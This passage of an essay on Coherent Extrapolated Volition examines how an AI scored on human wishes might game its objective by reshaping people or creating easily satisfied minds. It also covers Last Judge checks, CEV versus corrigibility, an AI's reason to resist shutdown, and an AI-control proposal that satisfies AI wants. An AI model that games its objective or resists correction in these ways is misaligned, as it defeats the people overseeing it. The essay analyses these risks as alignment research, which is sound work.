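Fixing the list of people whose wishes count is not enough if the AI's score still depends on their current satisfaction. The AI could alter the 1,000 existing people so that each needed only 10 units to reach 1.0, and would then score 1,000 instead of option A's 900. To prevent this, the builder also has to specify that the AI use people's wishes from before it began to influence them. The "initial" objective that Carroll and colleagues tested also uses these earlier wishes, but it can hold people to wants they would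 have outgrown. Extrapolating the earlier wishes is meant to avoid that problem, provided the AI does it correctly.

A builder may miss the danger in a goal by thinking only of the good things it would encourage. *Fake Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post about simple goals for powerful AI, discusses someone who wants the AI to maximise complexity. Asked about parental love, this person replies that the AI will encourage mothers to love their children, because the relationship between parent and child is complicated. But an AI that really searched for the most complexity would also look for anything more complicated than that relationship. Someone who defends "satisfied extrapolated volitions" as a goal could similarly point out that most people, on reflection, want friendship and freedom, but the AI would go on to look for minds that wanted less.

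The builder could instead add a rule against creating easily satisfied people. Yudkowsky objected to building lists of principles into the starting procedure, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a list of ten would leave out the rest. He guessed that whatever replaced the procedure would contain a bill of rights, but thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. The drawbacks of the rules for valuing new people support his caution.

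### Regret and the Last Judge

CEV is meant to prevent some mistakes by counting regret that the AI can predict. Yudkowsky writes, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Suppose people generously agreed to make way for the newcomers, and the AI foresaw that they would bitterly regret it once their resources ran out. That regret would count against option B from the start.

But easily satisfied people would have nothing to regret, and neither would existing people whom the AI had altered to be content. Arbital describes a related problem with asking what a civilisation would think a thousand years from now. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and even without the AI, people might by then have accidentally made themselves blissful while trying to modify their brains. Predicted regret is therefore useful only if it comes from minds that have changed in ways people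 would accept as improvements. The reasoning could also be circular, because the regrets of future people are supposed to guide the AI's decision, but that decision affects who those people are and what they regret. Yudkowsky was still working on that problem in 2004.

Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome. If they could see it, they would be tempted to keep adjusting the procedure until it produced the future they personally preferred. Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts at defining the procedure.

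A Last Judge who saw 1,000 people starving so that 100,000 others could enjoy the sight of a stone would very likely say no. A slow change would be harder to judge, such as one in which people freely chose over several centuries to have fewer children and create more digital minds that are content with little. Yudkowsky points out that someone from 1800 would find much of the America of 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A judge from today might reject a good future for equally bad reasons. A judge who can only say yes or no to the whole outcome also can't accept the new minds while protecting the people they might displace.

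Arbital describes a further check, in case most of humanity would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, who could reject the result for humanity as a whole but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power to. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down safely. This check gives the newly created people some protection against cruelty, but it protects existing people less, because a wish to create as many contented people as possible may come from concern for others, and the contributors might share it.

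### People inside the calculation

An AI might create new people before it had worked out whether anyone wanted them. To predict what a person would think after fifty more years of learning and argument, it might have to model that person's mind in great detail, and a sufficiently detailed model might itself be a person.

Yudkowsky replies that he can imagine how other people would behave without creating new people in his head. The AI might also need only the general opinions of a population, which could be easier to predict than any individual's. For instance, it might predict with 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with a proposal. But he concedes that forbidding the AI to use sentient models could bias its predictions or stop it from starting. The ban might even prevent the AI from finding out which simulations people would consider sentient. He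 offers no solution and tells readers to ask him again in a year.

If the AI modelled each of the 1,000 existing people developing in 100 possible ways, to see how unpredictable their wishes were, it would run 100,000 models, the same as the number of newcomers in option B. If those models were people, switching them off would kill them, and keeping them running would take resources from everyone else. An AI with an open-population objective could raise its score by making the models contented and running more of them than it needed. The fixed score gives the AI no reason to do this, but it leaves the decision about what happens to the models to people who may not know the models exist.

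### CEV as a target in 2026

Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV as the goal of the first very powerful AI. On Arbital, he suggests that this AI should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger from AI, and that CEV might be what everyone agrees to try next. He thinks even an instruction such as "know more" is complicated and depends on values. Before an AI could follow CEV, it would probably need to be able to learn what people mean by their instructions, which is already a hard problem.

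Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) compares CEV with corrigibility, an AI's property of letting people correct it or switch it off. An AI that followed CEV successfully would want exactly what people want on reflection, so it could safely refuse to be stopped. A corrigible AI need not share all our wishes, but it has to accept correction. Yudkowsky judged CEV far out of reach for a first attempt because it is too complicated to teach an AI without the chance to fail and try again. He thought corrigibility was less unworkable but still deadly to rely on, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. He compared teaching corrigibility to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555.

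This difference matters if the builder forgot to fix whose wishes count. People could stop a corrigible AI when it first began to neglect them in favour of newly created people. An AI built to follow CEV without accepting correction would carry on, and with the wrong base it would have no reason to regard the neglect as a mistake.

Yudkowsky became even more doubtful about CEV after Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in one method of combining people's wishes. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans", meaning people without enhanced intelligence, even if they had a long time to think about it. These are his judgments about difficulty, and no one has tested them by trying to build such an AI. People still discuss CEV when they consider what a good outcome would be. LessWrong's general entry on CEV, last edited in April 2026, presents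 it mainly as an argument that programming an AI with what we think we want would not be enough.

Some researchers reject the aim as well as the timing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes CEV as perhaps the purest form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help us discover, and considers that idea not very useful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls CEV a historical precursor, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. It favours helping many people and organisations pursue a variety of goals, starting now. Under that approach, no single AI would decide whether to fill the world with new people, although any of those organisations might decide to create some.

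*Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, and it keeps CEV's interest in idealised wishes. But it objects that CEV makes everything depend on what humanity would want, so nobody can say what the AI should do until they have solved the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. For example, an AI would still have to tell the truth even if it concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of a kind deception.

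This standard would prevent the AI from tricking people into agreeing to option B. It would still allow option B if the AI were open about it, unless the rules also required the AI to keep supporting existing people. Laws against killing might not be enough, since the AI in option B only has to stop giving these people resources.

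## What informed people might think of making easily satisfied people

An AI scored only on the wishes of existing people will create easily satisfied people if the existing people would want that enough. In the worked example, a very slight concern for each newcomer is enough. Nobody has extrapolated anyone's wishes, so the evidence about what people would want is the reasons they would have to weigh and the opinions they hold now.

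### What such lives might lack

Most people want love, friends, challenging work and some variety, and they hope future people will want these things too. Someone who feels this way could conclude that a world of 100,000 people watching a stone had lost nearly everything worth having, even though every one of them is at 1.0.

Much depends on whether that judgment is right. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. If well-being also includes knowledge, friendship and beauty, that future has lost almost everything of value. If only experience counts, a future of striving and friendship wastes resources that could have supported more happiness machines. They don't say which view is correct, but argue that there is often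 no safe option that would turn out well on most reasonable moral views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on contentment, freedom from suffering, love, variety and challenge. A future of digital minds whose lives are pleasant, loving and varied but never difficult might score 1 on the first four and 0.05 on challenge. Its average is 0.81, but its product is 0.05. An ordinary future that scores 0.7 on all five has a lower average, 0.7, but a higher product, about 0.17. Someone who multiplies the scores would not think that more contentment made up for the loss of challenge. This is only their toy model, and a person who saw no value in challenge would leave it out.

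Contentment can also result from deprivation. The social theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women who ask for little because they have never been able to expect more. If satisfaction were all that mattered, teaching such a woman to stop wanting an education would be as good as building her a school.

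This is wrong partly because she could still benefit from the school. Her low expectations leave some of her abilities unused, and her contentment gives other people an excuse not to help. An AI that built people with ordinary human abilities, but only the wants that 10 units can meet, would put them in the same position. The comparison fails for a being that could never enjoy anything except a stone, because it has no unused abilities and there is nothing better to offer it. An AI could therefore avoid the objection by building simpler minds. Since most people would presumably like that even less, adaptive preferences can't fully explain what troubles them.

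### Petersen's case for designing people

In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen defends making people who want what their makers choose for them to want. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build almost any kind of person, out of either biological molecules or metal and plastic, and asks which kinds we may use it to make.

Petersen imagines a button that combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than existing fertility treatments. Another button produces someone with an unusually strong love of mathematics. Natural selection might eventually produce an identical person, and Petersen thinks it would be odd to call only one of them free. The same reasoning applies to a person who most enjoys helping others. The most controversial buttons produce people who take great joy in menial work, such as washing and folding laundry. Petersen finds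 it surprisingly hard to say why pressing those would be wrong when pressing the others is not.

Petersen answers the objection that a life of laundry is unfulfilling by arguing that creating the launderer harms nobody. Before the launderer's desires existed, there was nobody to harm, and pressing the button for a sculptor would have created a different person. He grants that it may still be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, because an act can be wrong for producing less well-being even if it harms nobody. But he argues that pressing both buttons only adds the launderer's worthwhile life to the sculptor's. If adding a worthwhile life were wrong whenever a better one was possible, we would have to prevent animals from breeding, and if the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours, we would have to stop having children.

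This is a good argument for allowing contented people when they take nothing from anyone else. It doesn't support option B, where every 100 newcomers use up what one existing person needs. Petersen prefers one sculptor to one launderer because the sculptor's life contains more well-being. By the same reasoning, 100 launderers would be better than one sculptor unless the sculptor's life contained 100 times as much well-being as a launderer's. Someone who values a newcomer's life at only a hundredth of a fully satisfied ordinary one would still value all 100,000 newcomers slightly more than the existing people at 0.9. To reject option B, that person would need another reason, such as the existing people's claim to go on living.

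Petersen also warns that dislike of simple contentment may be prejudice. John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and he held that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Petersen points out that a launderer might watch a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer the laundry. He admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about his own conclusion, but he gives the feeling little weight because people have had similar gut reactions to people of a different skin colour, religion or sexual orientation.

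The comparison with prejudice is most convincing when the contented people already exist. Treating their lives as worthless because they like laundry would be much like other kinds of contempt. The comparison is less convincing as an explanation of why someone would decline to create them. A person can love dogs, and think a dog's life is good for the dog, without wanting dogs to take humanity's place. Still, extrapolation is meant to discount feelings that people would disown. If disgust were someone's only reason for declining, their extrapolated wishes might favour creating contented people more than their present wishes do.

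### People who are content but serve nobody

Other philosophers think that whoever designs a willing servant wrongs the servant. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that if AI systems came to have moral status, designing them to serve us willingly would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) grants that such servants could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy, but objects to their creators' attitude, which it compares to the vice of manipulativeness. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI deserving human-level moral consideration should have a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

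On autonomy, Petersen answers that nobody chooses the wants they are born with. Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on hunger, and a launderer who is really a person could likewise reason their way out of doing laundry. Petersen says it would then be wrong to make them continue. Until then, their makers use them as a means, but not merely as a means, because the launderers are pursuing their own ends.

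Stone-watchers have no master, so the parts of the objection about obedience don't apply to them. They also wouldn't teach anyone to expect service, although people used to neighbours who are content with 10 units might lose patience with those who need 1,000. The complaint about the designer's reasons for choosing these wants still applies. In option B, the AI makes the newcomers want a stone because that raises its score, so their contentment serves the AI's purpose much as clean laundry serves a household's.

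The complaint would be weaker if existing people wanted contented newcomers for the newcomers' own sake and let them develop other wants. But letting them do so would take more resources. Suppose one newcomer in 100 came to need 1,000 units, as existing people do. The average newcomer would then need 19.9 units instead of 10, and the budget would support about 50,000 of them instead of 100,000. If one in ten came to need that much, the budget would support about 9,200. Someone who took autonomy seriously would have reason to doubt that the newcomers would stay easy to satisfy.

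### Installing easy wants in AI systems

AI developers may soon face a small version of this choice. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) responds to the worry that AI systems will develop wants their developers never intended. Some of these would be easy to satisfy, such as wanting a grader to give the AI's work a high score. The post proposes that developers satisfy such wants as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Most of its reasons concern safety, but one is that developers might have moral obligations to the AI.

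The post compares these wants to hunger. Hunger isn't a noble motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, and almost anyone who had to steal to eat would do so. Meeting a want that an AI already has is like feeding someone hungry, and nobody objects to that on the grounds that the designer chose the want. It is less clear that current systems have such wants. In trials described in the post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was offered rewards. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial, declined to choose in another, and wrote that it was not confident it had stable preferences.

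In the discussion that followed, someone asked whether developers should train AI systems to have such wants just so the developers could satisfy them, and received an enthusiastic reply. One suggestion was to make an AI want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular executive's desk. Each year the cube stayed there would count about 21 percent less than the year before, so half of the possible satisfaction would come in the first three years. A drawback was that strengthening a craving for reward, which AI systems may have anyway, would probably be easier.

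If an AI with this want had moral status, it would be like a stone-watcher whose makers could take away the stone. Under the post's proposal, the AI gets what it wants only if developers don't catch it undermining their control. Giving someone a want to gain that kind of leverage over them is closer to manipulation than anything in option B, where the newcomers are satisfied unconditionally. Petersen's defence of designed wants doesn't obviously justify this, because he thinks makers have duties to the people they design. He says that if the launderers ran out of laundry, we would be obliged to dirty some clothes for them, and by the same standard developers would be obliged to give the AI its cube.

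Employers don't create their employees' need for money, which weakens a developer's possible defence that employers also withhold pay for misconduct. A better defence is that an AI with harmless wants may be much safer than one with ambitious wants. That might justify the practice during a dangerous period, but it gives people no reason to want a world full of such minds.

### What people say now

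*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, all from the United States and nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Several experiments used a scale from -100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with 0 for a neutral life. In the table, scores out of 7 are averages, and 4 means no preference or no difference.

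| Question | Participants in the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In a world of extremely happy and extremely unhappy people, what share must be happy for it to be better that the world exists? | 474 | About 75 percent |
| The same question, with mild happiness and equally intense mild unhappiness | 278 | About 62 percent |
| Is a world of a million neutral people better with one extremely happy person added? | 157 | Yes, 5.06 |
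| Is it better to add an extremely happy person to an empty world, or to one with 10 billion neutral people? | 369 | Yes to both, 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the full one |
| Are 100,000 people at +90 better than 1,000 at +100? | 461 | Yes, about 4.8 on gut feeling and 5.0 after reflection |
| Are 100,000 people at +50 better than 1,000 at +100? | 461 | No, about 2.7 on gut feeling and 3.3 after reflection |

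On average, participants did not think that adding happy people is morally neutral. They cared about both total and average happiness. Option B raises both if a newcomer's satisfaction counts as happiness, so a careless reader could take the survey as support for it.

But the questions differ from option B in important ways. Caviola and colleagues described the added people as living in bliss and joy, not as having few wants, and nobody in these scenarios had to give up anything for them. Participants also judged which world was better, not what anyone should do to bring it about, and those judgments can differ. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes a further survey in which Caviola and others asked people when they would push a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly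 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared with three to one in the first row of the table. Option B has exactly 100 newcomers for every person the AI abandons, so it would be right at that limit even if the abandoned people were not already alive with plans of their own.

Some answers also contradicted each other. In one experiment, participants compared a world of 1,000 people at a happiness level of -100 with a world that had the same people plus 1,000 more at -90. On average they preferred the second, apparently because its average happiness is higher. Yet when asked in general terms, the same group said it is bad for such unhappy people to come into existence. Another experiment compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40, and only 47 percent of participants recognised that two such populations have the same total happiness. Those who got such questions right still preferred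 higher averages, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the preference.

Reviewers for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, urged caution too. Stijn Bruers was only weakly confident that people reject the view that adding happy lives is neither good nor bad, because he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. Reinstein, summing up the reviews, called the study a strong start that needs further work.

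Even a perfect survey of present opinion would be weak evidence about extrapolated wishes, because people answer without the knowledge, time and discussion that CEV assumes. Caviola and colleagues came closest to supplying these when they told some participants to think long and hard and others to go with their gut feeling. Thinking harder moved answers towards larger totals. When asked about 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 at +70, participants relying on gut feeling leaned towards the smaller group (3.51), while those who reflected leaned slightly towards the larger (4.21). The shift suggests that reflection might increase people's concern for added lives. But a few minutes' thought about an online questionnaire is little evidence of what people would conclude after years of reflection.

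### Whether concern keeps growing with numbers

The AI's choice depends more on how much people would care about the last newcomer than on whether they would welcome the first few. Under the earlier formula for concern that levels off, L × N ÷ (N + 1,000), with L at 2, option B beats option A. But the AI can do better than either by taking about 14 percent of each existing person's resources and creating about 13,900 newcomers, which scores about 2,640 against option B's 1,980. If each newcomer is instead worth 0.00001 however many there are, every transfer of resources raises the score by the same amount, so no compromise beats option B.

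Wealth widens the difference. The table compares the original budget with one 10,000 times larger.

| Concern for newcomers | Original budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 for each newcomer | Existing people at 0, with 100,000 newcomers | Existing people at 0, with 1 billion newcomers |
| Levels off at L = 2 | Existing people at about 0.77, with 13,900 newcomers | Existing people at 0.9, with about 1 billion newcomers |

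Greater wealth does not protect the existing people if concern for newcomers grows in proportion to their number. If that concern levels off, the AI leaves the existing people alone, because the 100 extra newcomers it could support by abandoning one existing person are worth less than a billionth of a point.

Caviola and colleagues found signs that the preference for more happy people levels off. They asked 789 participants about civilisations that would last for millions of years without running short of resources. Those asked about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average rating of 5.12 out of 7. The average fell to 4.33 for 10 million people against 1 million, and to 3.71 for 10 billion against 1 billion, which means they preferred 1 billion. Their median ideal size was 1.5 million people.

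However, most of that fall may have little to do with happiness. When the researchers asked about civilisations whose inhabitants' lives were exactly neutral, the averages still fell from 4.65 to 3.48, about four fifths as much. Participants seem to have disliked enormous civilisations in general. Several mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out, and an informed person might drop that worry.

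Reflection might also make people's concern more proportional to the numbers involved. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people offered roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Most people would probably call that a mistake once they noticed it, because the last bird suffers as much as the first. The argument is strong for birds that already need help but weaker for new people, because nobody suffers if the AI never creates the hundred-thousandth stone-watcher. People who think of that person as missing out on a good life will probably care in proportion to numbers, while those who just like the idea of a world with some contented people in it may feel that a thousand are enough.

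### Whether there is one right answer

In *Population ethics without axiology*, Lukas Gloor argues that people can give these different answers without any of them being mistaken. He doubts that there is a true axiology, or theory of what is valuable in itself. On his account, things are good because they matter to someone's interests or goals. This gives fairly clear guidance when the people involved are settled in advance, but it stops giving guidance when we are deciding whom to create, because how many people will have goals and what those goals will be are not yet fixed.

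Gloor compares "doing the most altruistic thing" to "athletic fitness", which means different things for a sprinter and a marathon runner. One altruist may focus on people who exist or are sure to exist. Another may give equal weight to possible people who would be glad to have been created. A third may attend to possible people who wouldn't mind never existing but would mind a bad life. Gloor thinks all three positions are defensible.

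He does set a limit for everyone, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk". Ambitious altruists may do more than respect other people's goals, but they may not violate that respect, and he calls it preposterous to think that killing people against their will could be a way of caring for them. On this view, even an altruist who longs for more contented people should reject option B, because it starves people who want to live. Such an altruist could still reasonably disagree with others about whether to use spare resources to add new people.

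Designed people create a difficulty for the second kind of altruist. To find out what possible people want, Gloor imagines that they exist and asks how they compare their lives with never having been born. An AI could design people who would be overwhelmingly grateful to exist, which would give it an endless supply of requests to create them. A stone-watcher with no opinion about whether it exists would make no such request, although its life might be just as good.

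Many philosophers and utilitarians think instead that when two people disagree about population ethics, at least one of them is wrong. Gloor quotes a question from utilitarianism.net about how a universe of flourishing lives could fail to be better than a barren rock. If it is simply true that the flourishing universe is better, a person who feels neutral about creating good lives is mistaken, and better information or clearer thought might correct them.

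Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes how such a correction might work. He argues that people can learn better ultimate goals by making their goals and beliefs fit together, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth over money. In one of his examples of a goal that fits badly, a woman who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self. But Petersen also reports the objection that someone could coherently want to maximise suffering. It seems at least as possible to coherently want as many contented people as the universe can hold, or to want none. Coherence may therefore rule out some confused views about new people without selecting a single correct one.

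*No Easy Eutopia* explains why an error would be hard to notice if there is a correct view. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Nobody in that future would complain, but because their contentment was engineered, it would not be evidence that earlier people had chosen well.

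The essay also gives a way to measure such a loss. A future has less than half the value of the best achievable one if a fair coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Someone who would be appalled at taking that gamble to avoid a world of easily satisfied people therefore values that world at more than half of the best, unless they object only to gambling itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most pleasant futures fall below half, but they accept that this isn't intuitively obvious. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of them adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be hollow, since our own world with all the harm removed might be worth no more than that.

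Enough information and reflection might lead everyone to the correct view, if there is one, and the AI would then have a single answer to act on. But if Gloor is right that there isn't, two people could know all the same facts, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether to fill an empty planet with people who are easy to please.

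## How divided wishes about new people would be combined

People might still disagree, after reflection, about whether to fill an empty planet with easily satisfied people. An AI following CEV would then need a method for combining their wishes into a decision, and the choice of method could determine whether the planet stays empty.

### What counts as agreement

In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes are coherent, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A wish counts for more if the person feels it strongly or has a settled philosophy behind it, and less if the person contradicts themselves about it. Yudkowsky suggests that 10 percent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might cancel out 60 percent with a slight, confused one.

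Under the proposal, the AI also needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, and opposition breaks up coherence more easily than support creates it. Suppose the AI predicts an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

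By the same reasoning, the AI would not create a galaxy of stone-watchers just because it predicted that our wiser selves would love one, but it might stop somebody else from creating one if it predicted that our wiser selves would be horrified. The AI needs more agreement to steer towards a more specific future, so option B would need especially wide agreement, since it commits the whole budget to one kind of person.

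Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky changed his mind about where they belonged. He had been mixing up a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He now assigned the rules to the pleasant world, and would keep them in the initial procedure only if they didn't make the procedure too hard to improve. He worried that people can hardly ever get rid of a rule requiring compromise if they have to compromise on how to remove it. He thought a side that won decisively enough might need to be able to rewrite the whole procedure.

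This change removes the guaranteed bias against creating people. Under the original rules, a minority that strongly opposed option B could probably block it. Under the revised version, a large enough majority could adopt a new procedure that requires less agreement, then use it to create the new people. Yudkowsky doesn't say how large the majority would have to be.

The AI must not invent agreement. If people's wishes conflict, Yudkowsky would let it try extrapolating further, or doing the steps in a different order, before concluding that humanity doesn't want anything in particular. He expects more agreement than the news suggests, because people hate different groups, so their hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. That might favour creating contented people, if goodwill towards strangers extends to those who don't exist yet.

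### One disagreement and four methods

Suppose the AI is considering a proposal to create easily satisfied people. Of the 1,000 existing people, 600 mildly oppose it (-1 each), 300 are indifferent (0) and 100 strongly want it (+8 each). Each score is how strongly a person favors or opposes the proposal compared with creating nobody, taking into account whatever that person would have to give up.

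| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimity | 10 percent in favour | The AI doesn't create them |
| Majority of those with a view | 600 against, 100 in favour | The AI doesn't create them |
| Sum of scores | 600 × (-1) + 100 × 8 = +200, or +0.2 per head | The AI creates them |
| Equal division of resources | 100 supporters control 100,000 of the 1,000,000 units | Supporters can create up to 10,000 |

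The near-unanimity requirement stops the AI from creating the newcomers, but the AI wouldn't necessarily stop anyone else from creating them. Only 60 percent of people oppose the proposal, so there is no near-unanimous wish for a ban. Under the 2004 rules a ban would need less agreement, but this split closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of a slight majority preference that a strong minority might cancel out. The AI might then neither create the newcomers nor forbid them, which would leave the decision to anyone able to create them. One LessWrong commenter expected an AI that acted only on near-unanimous wishes to deliver better health, optional death, tastier food and a house for everyone, and not much more.

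The majority vote ignores how much people care, so the result would be the same if the supporters' score were +8,000. Adding the scores takes strength of feeling into account, but the answer then depends on a comparison that is hard to make. The sum is zero if the supporters' score is +6, so the AI would reject the proposal if it had judged their feelings to be just over a quarter weaker.

Equal division lets people act on their own wishes with their own share. At 10 units per newcomer, the supporters' 100,000 units would be enough to create 10,000 people in addition to the original 1,000, but the supporters would have nothing left to live on. If each supporter kept half and their satisfaction fell in proportion, they would drop from 0.9 to 0.45 and create 5,000 newcomers. The other 900 people would stay at 0.9, so this method can't lead to option B unless everyone volunteers. If the budget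 were 10,000 times larger, the supporters could keep themselves at 0.9 and still create almost 100 million newcomers. The 600 opponents would get no say, even though some of them might object to the newcomers' existence and not just to giving up resources for them.

Equal shares are open to dispute. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that giving everyone equal weight greatly reduces the influence of many people, including nearly every researcher, investor and regulator. Someone who suddenly became dictator of the world could divide everything equally or leave it as it was, and people could reasonably object to either choice.

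Yudkowsky had another reason for not starting with a separate AI, or a separate wish, for each person. People who started with that arrangement could not change its basic rules together, whereas people who started by acting together could still choose it later. He also worried that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating that mind alone might turn the child into something else. Similarly, if the AI consulted only the stone-watcher, it might find no wish for a fuller life.

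### A majority with nothing to lose

All four methods consult only people who already exist. The danger is clearest in Yudkowsky's example, where a selfish 80 percent would let people create and torture innocent beings because the rule would not harm the voters themselves. He adds that this majority might vote to exclude the other 20 percent from the procedure, or to make sure that those people grew up selfish too.

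Giving weight to strong feelings helps the minority only if the majority doesn't care much. Suppose each member of the 20 percent scores the rule at -1 and each member of the 80 percent gains 0.1 from the extra freedom. The sum is 0.08 - 0.2 = -0.12 per person, so the AI rejects the rule. If each member of the majority gains 0.3 instead, the sum is 0.24 - 0.2 = +0.04, and the AI accepts it. Neither sum includes the suffering of the beings themselves.

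In Arbital's hopeful example, most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals once a powerful AI had met their needs, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. In its grim example, 90 percent of people enjoy ruling over artificial slaves so much that their enjoyment outweighs the strong objections of everyone else.

Equal division would do even less for the victims. If 100 sadists each had an equal share, their combined 100,000 units could support 10,000 victims who needed 10 units each. Equal division best protects existing people from option B, but it gives new people the least protection unless everyone first agrees to limit what people may do with their shares.

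Brian Tomasik raised similar worries in *CEV*, a utilitarian critique posted on LessWrong in 2013. He did not want the AI to consult people who would spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, or create universes in laboratories because it would be cool. A commenter replied that people who want others to suffer eternal torture want it far less than the victims would want to avoid it. That is a good reply when the victims are among the people the AI consults, but it fails for beings who don't yet exist, because they have no minds in which the AI could find the opposing wish.

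New people therefore depend on the concern of people already in the extrapolation base. Arbital accepts that someone who wants the AI to protect animals might have to use bargaining strength that others could use for themselves. The same would apply to anyone who spoke for people not yet created. Giving new people their own say would change this, but it would also give existing people a reason to create supporters.

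One person who questioned Yudkowsky about the 80 percent case was uncomfortable that CEV would put basic rights to a vote. Yudkowsky answered that even if you think a right holds whatever anyone believes, the AI has to learn about it from you, because it is recorded only in people's minds. He argued that if most people would reject your view even on reflection, writing it into the procedure lets a minority rule over them. He imagined terrorists building the AI who sincerely wanted to avoid mistakes. He would not want them to write in their own sacred principles, so he thought he should not write in his.

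Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. His argument is more convincing against a ban on creating easily satisfied people than against a ban on torturing the people you create. Thoughtful people disagree about whether contented stone-watchers would be good or bad, and a ban would settle the matter for everyone. A rule against torture wouldn't settle that dispute or tell anyone what kind of life to lead, and without it, beings who had no chance to vote on it could be harmed. But a programmer who added that one rule would have to explain why it belonged there and the rules other people care about most did not.

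### Who gains power from voting, adding and bargaining

Later critics tried to work out who would control an AI that combined the wishes of billions of people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines this question for several versions of CEV, starting with voting rules. A voting rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it always picks an option that would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Any AI that met the criterion would hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war to get this policy, but a sufficiently powerful AI could carry it out at no risk to the majority.

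Adding up wishes can instead hand control to a single person. Before adding, the AI has to put everyone's scores on a common scale, and one way is to stretch or shrink them until each person's scores vary equally across all the options. The post imagines Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one outcome and the lowest score to everything else. With n options, the scaling works out as follows:

Bob's favourite outcome beats every other by about √n

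the best outcome beats the worst by 2 for someone who likes half the options and dislikes the rest

Bob would outvote 999 such people once √n exceeded 1,998, at about 4 million options. To outvote 8 billion, he would need about 256 billion billion options, but an AI that could rearrange the world in any way would have far more. So if Bob would accept only a universe full of one exact kind of stone-watcher, he would get it.

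This objection applies only to some ways of scaling wishes. Under the zero-one rule that Hausman considered, Bob would score his favourite outcome only 1 point above the rest, so two people with strong enough opposing wishes could outvote him.

Bargaining was meant to make majorities listen to minorities. Arbital describes a method based on Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", which he designed for one person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, and they can use most of their influence on one decision if it matters a great deal under their theory. In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people. They negotiate as if, without a deal, a lottery would choose one person to decide everything. Even a large majority then has a reason to compromise, because the lottery might choose someone from the minority.

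The flaw that Thomas Cederborg pointed out is that the lottery rewards people who would do terrible things if they won. Arbital's 2023 note gives an example in which 1 percent of people would create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would choose heaven, the lottery is worth this much to an ordinary person:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-100) = -0.01

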